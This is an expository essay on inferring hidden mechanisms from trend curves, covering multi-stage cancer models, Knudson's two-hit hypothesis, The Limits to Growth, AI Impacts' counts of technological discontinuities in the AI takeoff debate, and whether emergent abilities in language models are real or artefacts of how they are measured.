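In the early 1950s several researchers noticed that, between the ages of about 25 and 74, death rates from cancer rise roughly with the sixth power of age, so the rate at 70 is about 64 times the rate at 35. One of them, C. O. Nordling, suggested that a cell becomes cancerous after seven successive mutations.

The reasoning goes as follows. Suppose a cell has to go through k changes in a fixed order, and that each change is rare and has a constant yearly probability, p₁ for the first, p₂ for the second and so on. The chance that a given cell has completed all but the last change by age t is roughly p₁p₂…pₖ₋₁ t^(k−1)/(k−1)!. It then has a chance pₖ of completing the last one each year. For a person with N such cells,

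cancer incidence at age t ≈ N p₁p₂…pₖ t^(k−1)/(k−1)!

On logarithmic scales for both incidence and age, this is a straight line with slope k − 1, so a slope of six suggests seven stages.

In *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (1954), the statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll tested the idea on deaths in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951. They looked at 17 types of cancer, counting men and women separately. For nine of them, all cancers of the digestive system, the slopes ranged from 4.97 to 6.48, which would fit six or seven stages. The other eight, including cancers of the lung, breast and prostate, didn't follow the line.

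Armitage and Doll explained the exceptions by saying that exposure to whatever causes these cancers changes over a lifetime. That kind of explanation could reconcile almost any theory with almost any curve, but they could check it for lung cancer. Old people in 1950 belonged to generations that had smoked fewer cigarettes, which could account for their surprisingly low death rates. When Armitage and Doll followed people born in the same five-year period as they aged, the shortfall disappeared.

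Armitage and Doll also had a good argument, based on the response to carcinogen dose, against one rival theory that the age curve couldn't distinguish from their own. Fisher and Hollomon had suggested in 1951 that cancer begins when six or seven cancer cells form a colony just big enough to keep growing. If so, incidence should rise with the fifth or sixth power of the dose, but in experiments it was usually closer to proportional to the dose. The multi-stage theory predicts a proportional response if the carcinogen affects only one of the stages.

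The timing of exposure offered another check. Early circumcision protects against penile cancer, and Armitage and Doll supposed that the first of seven changes can occur only before the operation. With the risk for uncircumcised men set at 1, their formula gave a risk of 0.77 for boys circumcised between the ages of 6 and 16, and the patient data gave 0.67. For men circumcised between 17 and 35, the formula gave 0.98 and the patient data 0.96. Armitage and Doll thought such close agreement must be largely a coincidence because there were so few patients.

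They did not claim to have proved that cancer has seven stages. Fewer stages would produce the same slope if one of the probabilities increased with age. They also noted that deaths from coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcers rise with age in a similar way, and that it is hard to believe all these diseases share a mechanism. This seriously weakens the argument, because a slope that appears in unrelated diseases can't be strong evidence for a particular number of steps in one of them.

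Three years later they put forward an alternative themselves, partly because no experiment had shown that cancer needs more than two stages. In *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (Armitage and Doll, 1957), the first change makes a cell multiply slightly faster than its neighbours. Its descendants form a growing clone, and cancer begins when one of them undergoes a second change. If the clone grows at a rate g, then

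cancer incidence at age t = N p₁ {1 − exp[−(p₂/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]}

In this model, incidence rises steeply without a long series of stages because the number of cells at risk keeps growing. Armitage and Doll found that, with clones doubling roughly every five years, the model fitted deaths from cancers of the stomach, intestines, rectum and pancreas about as well as straight lines did.

The table compares a six-stage model, in which incidence rises with the fifth power of age, with the two-stage model. The two-stage column uses the values that Armitage and Doll fitted to stomach cancer in people born around 1881 (g = 0.13 a year and p₂/g = 0.00032). Both columns set incidence at age 30 to 1.

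| Age | Six stages | Two stages and a growing clone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 32 | 35 |
| 70 | 69 | 62 |
| 80 | 135 | 66 |

Between ages 30 and 70, the models stay within 14 per cent of each other, while incidence rises more than sixtyfold. They differ by a factor of two at ages 20 and 80, but Armitage and Doll had left out people that young and that old because few young people die of these cancers and the recorded causes of death in old people were unreliable. The two-stage model also has an identifiability problem, since the age curve determines g and the product N p₁p₂ but not N, p₁ or p₂ separately.

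Better data on age have not settled the number of stages. Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, fitted a related model to pancreatic cancer rates among American women and got similar fits with 7, 10 and 13 stages. In their model, each person's risk rises and then levels off at an age that depends on their susceptibility. The rate for the whole population can still keep rising, because more people reach the high level as they age.

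To see how risk changes within individuals, Yasui and Liu looked at people who had already had cancer in one kidney. If individual risk followed the population curve, their risk of cancer in the other kidney should have climbed steeply over the years. Instead, it stayed constant for decades, whatever their age at the first diagnosis, and earlier researchers had found the same for breast cancer. People who get cancer once are not typical, and their treatment may affect their later risk. But the rate of second cancers gives a direct estimate of the plateau, which the population data cannot provide. Yasui and Liu could fit those data equally well with a plateau of 0.5 per cent a year, or with 1 per cent and half as many susceptible people.

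### Two hits in retinoblastoma

The geneticist Alfred Knudson learned more in 1971 from only 48 patients, because he could compare two groups. Retinoblastoma is an eye cancer that affects about one young child in 20,000. Cowell (1991) estimates in *The genetics of retinoblastoma* that about 40 per cent of cases have a genetic basis. Children with the inherited form usually develop several tumours, often in both eyes, and develop them earlier than other patients.

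Knudson proposed that every tumour requires two events in the same cell. Children with the inherited form are born with the first event already present in all their cells, so they need only one more. Other children need both. If the one remaining event happens at a constant rate a, the fraction of eventual patients whose cancer doctors have not yet diagnosed at age t is

e^(−at)

If a cell needs two events, the number of cells that have had the first one grows with time. The rate of new tumours therefore rises in proportion to age, say as bt, and the undiagnosed fraction is

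e^(−bt²/2)

On a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, the first formula gives a straight line and the second a curve that bends downward. Suppose half of each group is diagnosed by the age of 12 months. By 24 months, 25 per cent of the one-event group would still be undiagnosed, compared with only 6 per cent of the two-event group.

Knudson described the results in a later lecture, *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers*. The cases with tumours in both eyes fell on a straight line, as they should if one event remained. The cases with tumours in one eye, most of which were not inherited, followed a curve compatible with two events. He also counted the tumours in children who carried the inherited mutation and found a good fit to a Poisson distribution with a mean of three, as expected if each tumour came from a single random event. With a mean of three,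 about 5 per cent of carriers (e^(−3)) should never develop a tumour. Cowell puts the actual figure at about 10 per cent, which is reasonably close for an estimate from so few patients.

Armitage and Doll had to infer the number of stages from the steepness of a single curve, so anything else that steepened it could mislead them. Knudson compared two groups with the same disease in the same organ at similar ages, and his theory predicted a particular difference between them. A delay between a tumour's start and its diagnosis, for instance, would affect both groups, so it is less likely to create that difference by itself. The comparison shows only that non-inherited cases need more events than inherited ones. The straight line and the tumour counts are the evidence that inherited cases need just one.

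Confirmation took years. In 1978 Knudson suggested that the two events disable the two copies of a single gene. Draper (1986), in *Second primary neoplasms in patients with retinoblastoma*, recounts that researchers knew where to look because they had known since 1963 of patients who were missing part of chromosome 13, always including a band called q14. In a 1982 survey, *The incidence and epidemiology of retinoblastoma in New Zealand*, Suckling, Fitzgerald and colleagues still regarded the number of events as an unsolved problem. Researchers isolated the gene, now called RB1, in 1986.

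Researchers could then check tumours for the two hits directly. *Mutation Spectrum of RB1 Gene in Unilateral Retinoblastoma Cases from Tunisia* reports that both copies of the gene were inactivated in 30 of 37 tumours from patients without a family history. *Second hit impels oncogenesis of retinoblastoma* reports that losing both copies was enough to start tumours in miniature retinas grown from a patient's cells. It also mentions an argument that two hits produce only a benign growth, which needs further changes to become malignant.

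Knudson was right that two hits matter, but his curves didn't show when they happen or what else a tumour needs. *Theoretical Study of Retinoblastoma in the Hereditary and Non-hereditary Processes* tested a model in which both hits occur while the retina is still growing. The model predicted far too few non-inherited cases, with the wrong distribution of ages.

### The Limits to Growth

Luria could grow as many cultures as he needed, much as AI researchers can train many small neural networks and look for hidden circuits inside them. Knudson had two groups of patients. People who model the whole world have only one history, as does anyone who forecasts AI from industry-wide trends.

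*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues, is probably the most famous attempt to model the world's future. It used a computer model called World3, which links population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution. In the main scenario, population and industry grow into the twenty-first century and then collapse as dwindling resources become more expensive to extract. About forty years later, researchers at the University of Melbourne compared the scenario with what had happened and found a close match. A *Guardian* article presented this as a sign that the early stages of collapse might begin soon.

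Scott Alexander disagreed in *The Guardian vs. Induction*. He drew a graph of the number of bears in Britain, supposedly from his own 1975 book, in which the existing trend continues until about 2015 and the bears then multiply catastrophically. The graph had been perfectly accurate up to the time he was writing, but only because it continued a trend, which is much easier than predicting a change. He then added two curves to a graph from *The Limits to Growth*, one with a soft landing and one with endless growth. By eye, both matched the data about as well as the collapse curve did.

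Alexander compares the mistake to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose "grue" describes things that look green until 2015 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen before 2015 fitted both the theory that emeralds are green and the theory that they are grue, so those observations couldn't support a prediction that emeralds would turn blue.

Early readings are weak evidence for either scenario, just as early points on a logistic curve are weak evidence of its ceiling. Suppose the collapse and soft-landing scenarios differ by 2 per cent in their predictions of industrial output in 2010, and the measurement has a typical error of 5 per cent. A reading exactly on the collapse curve would favour collapse by only 1.08 to 1. If the scenarios later differ by 20 per cent, a reading on the collapse curve with the same error would favour collapse by about 3,000 to 1. The ratio would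 be lower for real scenarios with adjustable parameters.

One commenter on Alexander's post objected that the collapse in *The Limits to Growth* isn't arbitrary in the way that grue is, because the book gives reasons for it. That is true, and it's a good reason to take the scenario more seriously than the bears. But the reasons concern processes that have little effect while resources are plentiful, so data from the growth phase hardly test them. Alexander accepts that the book may contain good arguments for collapse, but says they have to stand on their own merits. The commenter is also right that the scenario's match with the data protects the book from one bad criticism, that a prediction of collapse after 2015 is refuted because there was no collapse in 1990.

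Another commenter noted that several of the matching graphs show closely related quantities, such as birth rates, death rates and population, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent graphs would be. A model that gets births and deaths right will automatically get population right, so the population graph adds almost nothing to the other two.

Later work partly answers Alexander by comparing several scenarios with the data. In 2021 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington tested four versions of World3. The two best fits were a scenario with twice the original resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, in which output declines without collapsing. The original main scenario, which earlier comparisons had favoured, was no longer among the closest. The extra years of data therefore helped to choose between scenarios,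 but they did not establish that a collapse is coming, since one of the two best-fitting scenarios doesn't have one. Herrington also found that the differences in fit were often small, and that the four scenarios diverge much more after 2020.

In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the parameters of World3 to fit the historical data better. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before, so the collapse doesn't depend on the exact parameter values chosen in the 1970s. This is weaker evidence that the real world will behave the same way, because the recalibration changed only the parameters and kept the equations that produce the collapse. A model with different equations might fit the same history equally well and level off gently, just as early data from a logistic curve fit many different ceilings.

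The most useful measurements will probably come from the late 2020s and the 2030s. If industrial output and food per person keep rising steadily through the 2030s, that will count against both of Herrington's best-fitting scenarios. A peak alone won't show which of the two is right, since output falls in both. The speed of the decline would be more informative, as would evidence that pollution is reducing harvests or shortening lives.

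Some evidence could appear before output peaks. In the original scenario, industry has to spend a growing share of its capital on obtaining resources, and output falls because too little is left for everything else. That share should start to rise while output is still growing. A sustained rise across many resources would support the proposed mechanism of collapse, and a flat or falling share would count against it, even if the graph of output looked the same in both cases.

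## Jumps in the history of technology

Ships, bridges, explosives and computers each have their own record of improvement, so researchers can count how often such a record contains a jump, whereas world modellers have only one history to study. People who argue about AI takeoff disagree sharply about whether this count is evidence about AI.

The best-known count of jumps comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the group's search for discontinuities in 37 technological trends, or 38 by the count in the project's tables. The group found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and five that clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events looked like jumps of at least ten years, but Grace did not think them clearly remarkable because the earlier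 data were too noisy or sparse.

The table lists the ten large jumps. Most of the sizes come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
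| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
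| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Turning a jump into years

For each new record in a trend, the researchers estimated how fast the trend had been moving and worked out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented. Then they subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. In general,

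linear trend: size of jump = (new level − old level) / yearly increase − years elapsed

exponential trend: size of jump = ln(new level / old level) / growth rate − years elapsed

If the trend in the example were exponential but still added two units a year at a level of 600, the jump would be 81 years instead of 95.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher chose which formula to use by judging the shape of the trend afresh at each data point. The researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly followed something else, and they generally didn't search for better-fitting curves. After two jumps in a row, they usually started a new, faster trend. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend.

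Nuclear weapons were a jump under either formula, but the size of the jump depends on which one is used. Conventional explosives went from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. With those round figures, the exponential formula gives a jump of about 5,600 years and the linear formula gives one of three million years.

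Measuring jumps in years also makes slow fields look jumpier than fast ones. If ships grow by half a per cent a year, a ship only 5 per cent larger than the last one is ten years ahead, while a quantity that doubles every year has to jump a thousandfold to be ten years ahead. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a ten-year jump, but AI moves fast enough that a very disruptive jump could fall short of that threshold. The image recognition trend also had only two years of earlier competition results to extrapolate from.

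### What a hand-picked sample does to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of discontinuous progress through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a cash bounty, and its researchers also searched for pictures of abrupt graphs. They then picked measures partly because a jump seemed likely, so the 32 per cent figure does not show how common such jumps are across all technologies.

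Suppose 50 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump. Because jumps are memorable, people suggest 30 of those 50 but only 60 of the other 950. One third of the suggested trends then contain a large jump, compared with 5 per cent of all trends. For this reason, AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. The researchers could also have missed some jumps, which would make the figures too low, because they studied some trends over limited periods. Grace came to think that jumps are more common than she had believed, partly because the team found many where it wasn't looking for them.

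Her post gives two base rates. The average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump in any given year, but such jumps made up about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend. The rates differ because a jump produces a lot of progress in almost no time. The yearly rate is the relevant one for whether AI will jump next year. But the dispute over takeoff is about whether AI will cross the level at which it becomes decisive in the middle of a jump, and the 14 per cent is more relevant to that. It comes from the same hand-picked trends, so it is probably too high as well.

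### How far ahead was the Great Eastern?

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's SS Great Eastern, launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, and 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it estimated the trend from the largest British warships, which were nearly as big as the largest ship of any kind in 1855. Their tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, grew from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or by about 0.43 per cent a year. The Great Eastern's tonnage was 22,990. At 0.43 per cent a year, warships would have needed 419 years to reach that size, but only three had passed since 1855, so the jump was 416 years. The table shows the same calculation under other growth laws.

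| Assumed growth of ships up to 1855 | Great Eastern's lead, in years |
| --- | --- |
| Linear since 1637 | About 1,790 |
| Exponential since 1637 | 416 |
| Exponential since 1804 | 214 |
| Exponential since 1839 | 129 |
| Ordinary hyperbola since 1637 | 115 |
| AI Impacts' steeper hyperbola since 1637 | 11 |

The steeper hyperbola in the last row is

tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. In this formula the growth rate rises with the cube of a ship's size, whereas in an ordinary hyperbola it rises in proportion to size. AI Impacts chose this form because it fitted the warship data well, which makes the fit less impressive than it looks.

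The 11 years also reveal almost nothing about the ship. The fitted curve goes to infinity in 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than about 11 years ahead of it. A ship of 10,000 tons, less than half the size of the Great Eastern, would have been 10.5 years ahead. (The 13 years come from repeating the exercise with displacement, the weight of water that a ship pushes aside.)

Warships also show jumps, but the sources count them differently. Assuming linear growth and then exponential growth, AI Impacts lists eleven jumps of at least ten years in tonnage, although its text gives ten at one point. It lists six in displacement, where Grace's post gives eight. All of them shrink below ten years under the steeper hyperbola, and the largest, for HMS Warrior in 1860, is nine years. Under an ordinary hyperbola the Warrior would still be about 37 years ahead, so this result depends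 on the particular curve that AI Impacts fitted.

The vanished jumps don't prove that there was a single underlying process. The Warrior was one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, and wooden ships had by then about reached the limit of what wood could bear. Iron was plausibly a new mechanism of growth. A smooth curve through the tonnages hides this change of material, just as a smooth benchmark trend could hide a change in how AI systems work.

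Later ships fitted neither forecast. The exponential trend since 1637 implied that a ship the size of the Great Eastern would not appear until 2274, while the steeper hyperbola implied that ships of any size would be possible by 1869. A longer ship appeared in 1899, and one with a higher gross tonnage in 1901. The forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at the length record in *Discontinuous Progress* and put the Great Eastern's lead at 41 years. That is a sensible measure of how early the ship came, but nobody could have calculated it in 1858.

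Brunel's ship was also a commercial failure. Its owners apparently never filled the holds, ran it at a loss for years and then sold it for use in laying telegraph cable. Christiano's claim covers only what many people are trying to improve, so one engineer's willingness to build something much too big is not a counterexample.

### Jumps that people could have seen coming

Some of the ten events fit the pattern described earlier, in which a hidden component has no effect on the trend until it passes a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none had the range. The Wright brothers' Flyer reached about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the speed that record-breaking liners averaged in 1909. If it could have flown 1,600 miles, it would have beaten the ships to that speed by only about six years. By the time a plane could cross without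 stopping, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as a liner.

Because rockets had the range to cross the Atlantic before planes could match their speed, the ballistic missile was bound to cause a jump in the record for crossing speed. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to travel at about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in aircraft. There was no sign of the jump in earlier crossing speeds, but Grace points out that an observer who tracked the speed of rockets separately could plausibly have forecast it.

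Jumps also tend to come with sharp changes in a trend's growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. After YBa₂Cu₃O₇, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, the first jump in an AI measure would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and forecasters who treated the jump as a one-off would adjust too slowly.

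### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps (Sempere 2020, *Added techprior database*). He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity. He thought that 19 did, 13 might, and 18 probably didn't. He rated 12 of the plausible ones as big, which gives a 24 per cent chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history.

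With only 50 cases, chance alone leaves a range of about 14 to 37 per cent. The bigger weakness is that Sempere relied on his own impressions, whereas AI Impacts used measurements. He also suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. Someone from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had marked seven of them as big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three. If the same share of his other big entries were confirmed, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10 per cent, would have had a large robust jump.

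When Sempere brought the figure into a discussion of AI forecasting in 2021, one commenter accepted 24 per cent as reasonable but disputed many of the entries:

- Petroleum took off after about 1850. The commenter replied that use of any better technology rises quickly when it replaces a worse one, and that the relevant measure is something like people's ability to heat their homes or travel.
- Ford greatly sped up the production of cars, but few people had tried to make that process fast before.
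- The MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Another commenter added that computing power per dollar improved at practically the same rate before and after its invention in 1959.
- Radar advanced very fast during the Second World War, but governments were also spending far more on it.

The same commenter did accept nuclear weapons and printing as jumps, and probably aluminium. Much of the disagreement is about which measure matters, so it raises again the problem of choosing a metric in advance.

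The commenter argued that even a correct 24 per cent would be too high for the AI question because it covers a field's whole history. If a field has a 24 per cent chance of one big jump, and the jump is equally likely to fall in any of five stages, the chance for the stage in which AI reaches human level is about 5 per cent. The commenter would go lower still because so many people already work on AI. The correction is fair, but it may go too far. Grace's 14 per cent suggests this if the stages are periods of time, and if they are levels, one jump can carry a field through several at once.

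### Whether ships and bridges are evidence about AI

These counts matter to the AI debate only if the history of other technologies is evidence about AI. In a 2021 discussion among Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky and several others, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether it is. Suppose there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Bensinger couldn't see why ships, bridges or explosives should have improved more abruptly in a universe where such an algorithm exists than in one where it doesn't.

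Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, answered that the record shows how lumpy innovation is. With thousands or millions of people contributing, including in computer science, most progress has come from many small improvements. He expects AI to accelerate wildly once it helps to improve itself, but he argued that supposing somebody also finds a secret algorithm with no cruder predecessors at just that moment adds a second unlikely event. Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, said roughly that the record shows how often one innovation beats the baseline by a wide margin when people put a lot of resources into improving something. On her account, the comparison between bridges and AI requires no other similarity.

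Yudkowsky rejected the connection. He compared Shulman and Christiano to observers at the dawn of the hominids who try to forecast human beings from how often earlier adaptations had helped a species in many environments at once, or who try to judge whether an animal will ever leave the atmosphere from how high various animals fly. He said he discussed ship sizes only hoping to understand why the other side found them relevant. He also knew of nobody in the past who had used this style of reasoning to make impressive predictions at the time.

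They are disagreeing about a likelihood ratio. Call the record of other technologies R, and let S be the hypothesis that a powerful new algorithm arrives without weaker versions first. Bensinger and Yudkowsky are in effect claiming that

P(R given S) / P(R given not S) = 1

or so close to 1 that it makes no difference. Shulman and Cotra think the ratio is well below 1. For that to be true, something has to connect the two, and their candidate is a general tendency of innovation to be smooth or lumpy.

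Suppose, using invented figures, that innovation is equally likely to be generally smooth or generally lumpy, and that a record as smooth as ours has a 60 per cent chance of occurring if innovation is smooth and a 20 per cent chance if it is lumpy. Seeing the record then lowers the probability that innovation is lumpy from 50 to 25 per cent. How much this changes the probability of S depends on how much more likely S is if innovation is lumpy.

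| Chance of S in a lumpy world | Chance of S in a smooth world | Chance of S before seeing the record | Chance of S after | Likelihood ratio against S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 1.4 |
| 38% | 2% | 20% | 11% | 2.0 |

The first row is Yudkowsky's position. In the other rows, the record counts against S, but less than one might expect, because it favours a smooth world by 3 to 1 and only part of that evidence applies to AI. The record may not even be smooth enough to favour a smooth world, since Grace found more jumps than she had expected.

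Bensinger's question and Shulman's answer are also about slightly different things. Whether a powerful algorithm exists depends on mathematics and physics, and we can't infer it from bridges. A reader commenting on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* made much the same objection, that trends in explosive yields can't reveal facts fixed by the laws of nature. But S also includes the claim that nobody will find a weaker version first. That depends partly on how people search, so the record of past searches seems at least somewhat relevant.

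To make the ratio differ much from 1, Shulman and Cotra would have to show that effort makes progress smoother across very different fields. AI Impacts left that question open. One hint is the finding that product features, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Buyers usually care about a product as a whole, so a single feature can improve suddenly while something else gets worse. The first Atlantic cable, for example, was a huge advance for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered a text of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight but were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. This fits Christiano's view, but the two groups of measures also differ in other ways and were not chosen at random.

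They would also have to show that the effort is going into the right approach. When many researchers work on the same approach, they find the easy improvements to it. Under the separate-process hypothesis, the decisive algorithm belongs to a different approach, which may have very few people working on it. If so, the best comparison is with small fields such as powered flight in 1903.

Yudkowsky's side would have to show that AI lacks the supposed connection, or that more direct evidence makes it unimportant. Bensinger argued for the second. He thought ten thousand examples from other technologies should change people's views only slightly, compared with the impact of human intelligence or a close look at what GPT-3, then the leading language model, could do. Shulman read some of the direct evidence the other way, since AI systems had passed human ability in one area after another over decades.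 Someone could also defend S by finding features that distinguish the technologies that jump, and showing that AI has them. Grace lists several for nuclear weapons: a newly discovered physical phenomenon, a sudden and massive investment, a late realisation that the weapons were possible, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. But this argument would rely on the same historical record that Yudkowsky considers irrelevant.

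Even a perfectly smooth trend line doesn't show which height corresponds to an important change in the world. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this point while granting that extending a steady line by a year or two often works. People who followed aviation before 1919 knew that a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

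## Experiments on hidden change inside neural networks

Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network in ways that aren't possible with an industry or an epidemic. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what the network does. Researchers who have the parameters can study them at every stage of training, switch off part of the network to see what breaks, or train it again from different random starting values. So when they infer something about the network's mechanism from a score, they can sometimes check it.

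Most of these experiments concern language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The standard measure of their success is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. As models get larger, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, but scores on particular tasks are often much less regular.

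### When smooth improvement looks like a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. A typical case is three-digit addition, for which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, quote scores of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion.

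A flat score can also be mistaken for evidence that improvement requires a different process. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much computation in training as GPT-3.

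In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simple explanation for most of the jumps. Many tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, then

chance of a perfect answer = p^L

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all four of four are right | Chance that all ten of ten are right |
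| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 41% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 96% | 90% |

Raising p, the chance of getting each token right, from 50 to 80 per cent adds about 11 points to the score on ten-token answers. Raising it from 80 to 95 per cent, a step half as large, adds 49. A graph of that score against model size can therefore show a sudden jump even if p rose steadily. Small tests make the effect worse. A model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing right in 100 questions, in which case it appears to lack the ability altogether.

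Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how ability is measured, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the improvement was gradual. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with 39 preferred metrics. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of those metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. On several tasks where Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct option.

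The formula is only approximate, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because a model's errors aren't independent. If the errors were perfectly correlated, a model would get either every token right or every token wrong, and the chance of a perfect answer would be p. Real models fall between independence and perfect correlation, so the formula can exaggerate how sharp the jump should be.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and found that the loss on six emergent tasks was improving at model sizes where the scores were still flat. They considered this explanation incomplete because it didn't let them predict the model size at which a score would rise sharply.

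A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence that a new process has taken over, because a steady process would often produce one too. The jump can still matter, because an all-or-nothing score is right for some purposes. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. In such cases, the smooth measure is mainly useful as a warning. To use it that way, someone has to choose it before the jump and know what level is good enough.

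### Jumps that survive a better metric

The p^L argument doesn't apply to questions with one-token answers, and Wei and colleagues had found emergence on several classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple choice also has a threshold, because a tiny change in probability can make the correct option more probable than the most probable wrong one. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over thousands of questions jumps only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size, which needs further explanation.

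Berti and colleagues also dispute the choice of smooth metric. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. They are right that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic skill, but it can still show that the outputs were changing gradually, so their objection doesn't support the claim that the jump was unpredictable.

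A more serious objection is that some jumps persist under continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Du and others, who tracked models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters during training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value and then rose abruptly, whatever the model's size. The rise was still abrupt under the Brier score, a continuous measure. In 2025 Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model learned almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. This threshold appeared in the loss itself, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that appear simultaneously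 in several continuous measures.

Other recent evidence seems to contradict this. Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues also summarise, compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But their samples mix many families of models, and if each family jumps at a different size, the average over all of them will still be smooth.

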